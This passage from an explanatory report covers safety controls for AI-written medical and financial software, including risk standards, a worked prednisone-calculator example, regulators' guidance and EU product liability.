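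The class sets how much work to do, while ISO 14971, the standard for managing medical device risks, covers what could go wrong. The maker lists the hazards, estimates how likely and severe each harm is, reduces the risks, checks that the measures work and keeps monitoring the product once it is in use. Makers must consider a safer design first, then a protective measure, and then a warning, an order that is especially relevant to small apps.

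A parent might enter a child's weight in pounds when the app expects kilograms. A safer design would read the weight from the hospital record, which is in kilograms. A protective measure would stop the calculation when the weight doesn't fit the child's age. A warning would be a "kg" label beside the box. A model asked to make the app safer could easily add only the warning, since that takes one line of code.

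DO-178C, the guidance that aviation authorities accept for software on aircraft, has five levels. The top level, for software whose failure could cause a crash, sets 71 objectives, compared with 26 for software whose failure would have only a minor effect. Two of its ideas would have helped in cases described earlier.

The software needs traceability, meaning that each requirement must lead to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and each piece of code must lead back to a requirement. Equifax's fixed date belonged to a test, so nobody could have traced it back to a requirement for live scores. Traceability also catches features that a model adds without being asked, but it doesn't reveal that a requirement was never written.

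The other is independence. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do much of the checking, because authors tend to test what they had in mind. For the same reason, an agent's tests of its own code are weak evidence.

DO-178C also requires makers to follow a coding standard. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots for C++ code that fully complied with one such standard, MISRA C++. An automatic checker found 13 to 67 violations in each program. The test used a single prompt and models that are now old, and 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations were in one line of sample data. When Umer pasted one violation back into ChatGPT, it fixed the line. A checker and a model can probably find and fix most violations together, but following every MISRA rule does not ensure that a dose formula is correct.

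### What a model can do, and what needs a person

A model can draft most of the paperwork. A current model asked for the hazards of a children's dose calculator would very likely list confusion between pounds and kilograms. It can also link requirements to tests, record what changed in each version and propose difficult test inputs. This matters because paperwork accounts for much of the cost of meeting the standards.

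Aviation rules offer a sensible test for how far to rely on an AI model. A tool needs no special approval if people check everything it produces, but if its output replaces a check and nobody verifies that output, the maker has to show that the tool can do the job. Using a model to write a dose formula that a pharmacist then tests is therefore a smaller problem than relying on a model to confirm that the formula is correct.

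Other requirements need a person, even if models keep improving. Somebody has to decide which patients the tool is for, accept the remaining risks and withdraw the tool when something looks wrong. A model can advise on all of these, but it won't be working on the ward next month, and it can't lose a licence or compensate a patient.

### One calculator from start to finish

The prednisone calculator is a good example because a doctor could build it in an afternoon. After long use of this steroid, the body may produce too little of its own steroid hormone, so a patient who stops too fast can become seriously ill. The dosing rule below is invented.

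The hospital first names an owner who has the authority to switch the calculator off, and a deputy, since junior doctors change wards every few months. The owner writes down the intended use in a sentence or two: only doctors on one ward may use the calculator, and only to plan the gradual withdrawal of prednisone in adults. *All developers' guidance*, from the UK health service's AI and Digital Regulations Service, also puts a statement of intended purpose near the start, along with a check on whether the software is a medical device.

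The doctor and a pharmacist then list the hazards, perhaps starting from a model's draft.

| What could happen | Possible cause | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The patient takes a fifth of the dose | The program assumes 5 mg tablets and the patient has 1 mg tablets | The doctor must select the strength, and the printout gives milligrams as well as tablets |
| The dose falls too fast | The code misreads the rule | A pharmacist works out test schedules by hand |
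| A child gets an adult's schedule | A doctor uses the program outside its purpose | The program asks for the patient's age and stops below 18 |
| A doctor uses an old rule | A phone keeps a saved copy | The program runs only from the hospital's server and shows its version |

Next, the pharmacist has to approve the specification. Suppose it reads: "Reduce the daily dose by 5 mg each week until it reaches 10 mg, then by 1 mg each week until it reaches zero." A patient on 20 mg a day takes 20, 15 and 10 mg a day in the first three weeks, then 9, 8 and so on, and finishes after 12 weeks.

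For the independent tests, a second pharmacist who hasn't seen the program works out 30 schedules from that sentence. For one that starts at 12 mg, the pharmacist writes 12, 10, 9, because the rule switches to small steps at 10 mg. The program gives 12, 7, 6, because its code subtracts 5 mg whenever the dose is above 10 mg, which is also a fair reading. The doctor never noticed the ambiguity because the ward's patients nearly always start on a multiple of five. The pharmacists rewrite the sentence to say that no 5 mg step may take the dose below 10 mg, and the model corrects the code.

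Thirty schedules provide little evidence about rare failures, for the reasons given under testing. They are a good way to expose a misunderstanding, especially when the person choosing them picks numbers for which two interpretations would give different results.

The calculator needs a security review even though it holds no patient data, because anyone who can change the code can change the doses. The reviewer checks who can edit the code and whether its ready-made components are genuine. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi cite a 2025 study in which 19.7% of the components that 16 models recommended didn't exist. Many of the invented names recurred, so an attacker can register one in advance and wait for someone's agent to install it.

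The ward then runs the calculator alongside its existing method for a month. Doctors write each schedule by hand before they see the program's version, and the patient gets the handwritten one. A pharmacist investigates every difference, since either version may be wrong. This is tedious, but it tests the program on real patients, whose cases include combinations that nobody thought of. It also shows how often doctors make mistakes by hand, which is the fairest standard for judging the calculator.

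If the results are good, two or three doctors start giving patients the program's schedules, and a pharmacist checks each one before it leaves the ward. Other doctors join later.

After that, the ward can't rely on complaints to find faults, because a patient has no way to know that 7 mg should have been 10 mg, so a pharmacist recalculates a few schedules every month. Each printout shows the program's version, and a copy goes into the patient's notes. If a version turns out to be faulty, the owner can restore the previous one in a minute, but a patient may still have a printed schedule with 12 weeks of wrong doses, and staff need these records to find and phone that patient. In *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (Khozam, 2025), a hospital pharmacist calls for versioning, audit trails and rollback that clinical teams own themselves.

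Any change to the code, even one that only makes the buttons bigger, requires rerunning the stored tests, and the pharmacist reviews the rule again if it changes.

The owner can collect all this in a safety case of perhaps two pages. Its main claim is that the calculator is safe enough for adults on this ward, which depends on three smaller claims. The pharmacist's approval supports the claim that the rule is right, the tests and the parallel run support the claim that the program follows the rule, and the monthly checks support the claim that somebody will catch the errors that remain. If the pharmacist stops doing the monthly checks, a reader can see which claim has lost its support.

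### What regulators have said about AI-generated code

Financial regulators have addressed this question most directly. In December 2025 Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, published *Orientierungshilfe KI* (2025), its guidance on applying the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) to AI. Under this guidance, the same rules cover human-written and AI-generated code. BaFin observes that AI assistants let business departments build complex applications themselves, and it expects staff in those departments to know the same things as IT staff, including how to test software. DORA makes no exception for software that staff build outside the IT department.

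Firms must also test more critical business processes more thoroughly, check source code for anomalies before live use, and have changes independently reviewed, with a fallback ready. BaFin also warns that generated code may call an outside AI service without the user's knowledge, which can turn an ordinary program into an AI system. This warning applies to any program a lender builds itself. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) notes that a firm's management stays accountable for these risks.

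HMRC, the British tax authority, published *Guidelines for using generative artificial intelligence if you're a software developer* in January 2026 for commercial tax products that use generative AI. It expects strong testing, version control, continuous monitoring and quick updates when the law changes. These practices would also suit a home-made tax calculator, but the guidance doesn't cover one that a freelancer builds for private use. Users remain responsible for their returns in either case. For accountants, ICAEW, a professional body in England and Wales, recommends documentation, security tests and user review of AI-generated code in *Cyber* (2026).

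The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed vibe coding in March 2026 and, according to Computer Weekly, considers the present risk intolerable for many organisations. Its head, Richard Horne, was more hopeful about the long run. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports that he described software written by hand as "consistently vulnerable" and argued that well-trained AI tools could improve on it. Endor Labs' benchmark supports both views, since the best secure score rose quickly during 2026 but was still below 40%.

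Health regulators have mostly written about AI inside a product. The FDA (2026) invited comments until 19 October on a discussion paper about devices in which a generative model is integral to the output or function (Katten, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*). An AI-written dose calculator that contains no generative model falls outside that definition and under the ordinary rules for device software.

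England already has rules that could cover the prednisone calculator. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 for makers of health software and DCB0160 for organisations that use it, require a hazard log, a safety case and a clinician as safety officer. NHS England is reviewing both. But compliance is poor. Researchers sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations and found 14,848 digital technologies in use. Only 17% had full safety assurance and 70% had no documented assurance, according to BMJ Group. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) reports that well-meaning clinicians often deploy tools without knowing about these duties.

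### Would such controls stop useful tools?

The NHS figures support the main objection to a long list of controls. If hospitals can't document the safety of software they knowingly run, they are unlikely to do so for a calculator one doctor built in an afternoon. Faced with the full list, the doctor may abandon the calculator or share it privately.

One reply is to require very little of low-risk tools. VIBE-HI proposes a short form that a clinician can complete in minutes, and a register of each tool's purpose, owner and review date. A Green tool needs little more. *AI-Assisted Development*, a handbook by the developer pacharanero for clinicians who program, draws a similar line. It welcomes AI coding as "unambiguously good news" and recommends vibe coding for prototypes and personal tools, but calls vibe coding unsafe for clinical software.

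The prednisone calculator is small but could do real harm, so it wouldn't qualify for a light tier. For tools like that, hospitals can make the controls easier to apply by providing an approved platform with logins, logging, version history and backups built in. The NCSC has raised the same idea, along with fixed technical limits on what a program can do if its code turns out to be unsafe. Commercial versions are arriving, and in March 2026 Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, announced a tool that lets any member of a health system's staff set up AI agents without code.

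A platform of this kind would have kept the medical practice's database from being left open, but it would not prevent an error such as a dosing schedule that drops from 12 mg to 7 mg. Running a dose calculator on the hospital's own system may also make it look more trustworthy.

Shared components deal with that part. If a national body published a tested function for withdrawing steroids, or for converting milligrams to tablets, agents could call it instead of writing a new one on every ward. Hundreds of hospitals would share the cost of one careful check, but any fault it missed would affect them all. A local program could also still give the function a weight in pounds instead of kilograms. Even so, this seems the most promising of the three replies, because it uses the expert's time on the part that an untrained operator is least able to judge. Somebody would have to pay for the library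 and keep it current, which a ward can't do.

A private tool also needs fewer of these steps. A patient with a home-made tracker needs no safety officer. They could ask a pharmacist whether the written rule is right, test the tracker on awkward cases such as midnight and a change of time zone, and keep reading the label for the first few weeks.

### Who is liable in the European Union?

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives manufacturers a stronger reason of their own to adopt these controls, which until now have mostly protected the people who might be harmed. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. Member states must write the directive into national law.

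The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which excluded that day, so the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May to "after 8 December". Some summaries, including the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, still give the old wording. Older software stays under the previous rules unless a substantial change makes it a new product. Extending an adults-only calculator to children would probably be a substantial change.

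The directive applies only to commercial activity, which can include supplying a product for free. It does not cover a tracker that somebody builds for a friend, or free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It probably covers a calculator that a hospital builds for itself, because the definition of a manufacturer includes those who make a product for their own use, and the recitals count products made for publicly funded services as commercial.

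Compensation covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover financial loss or discrimination on their own. A child injured by receiving 660 mg instead of 300 mg could therefore have a claim. A taxpayer who overpays, or an applicant who is wrongly refused credit, would have to rely on other law.

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume the defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence. It must also presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely and full proof would be excessively hard, for example because the technology is complex. A hospital with a specification, test results and a record of versions can answer such a claim much better than one whose only record is a deleted chat.

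A warning doesn't make a defective product safe, and a contract can't remove the maker's liability for it. Makers can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but this is judged by the most advanced knowledge available, not by what the maker knew. A doctor who makes software therefore can't use their inability to read its code as a defence.

It is less clear whether the company behind the coding model would share liability. The directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers of those systems, so a patient could argue that a model that writes faulty dose formulas is defective. The company would reply that the calculator caused the injury and that its model followed a vague request. No court has yet had to decide between these arguments.
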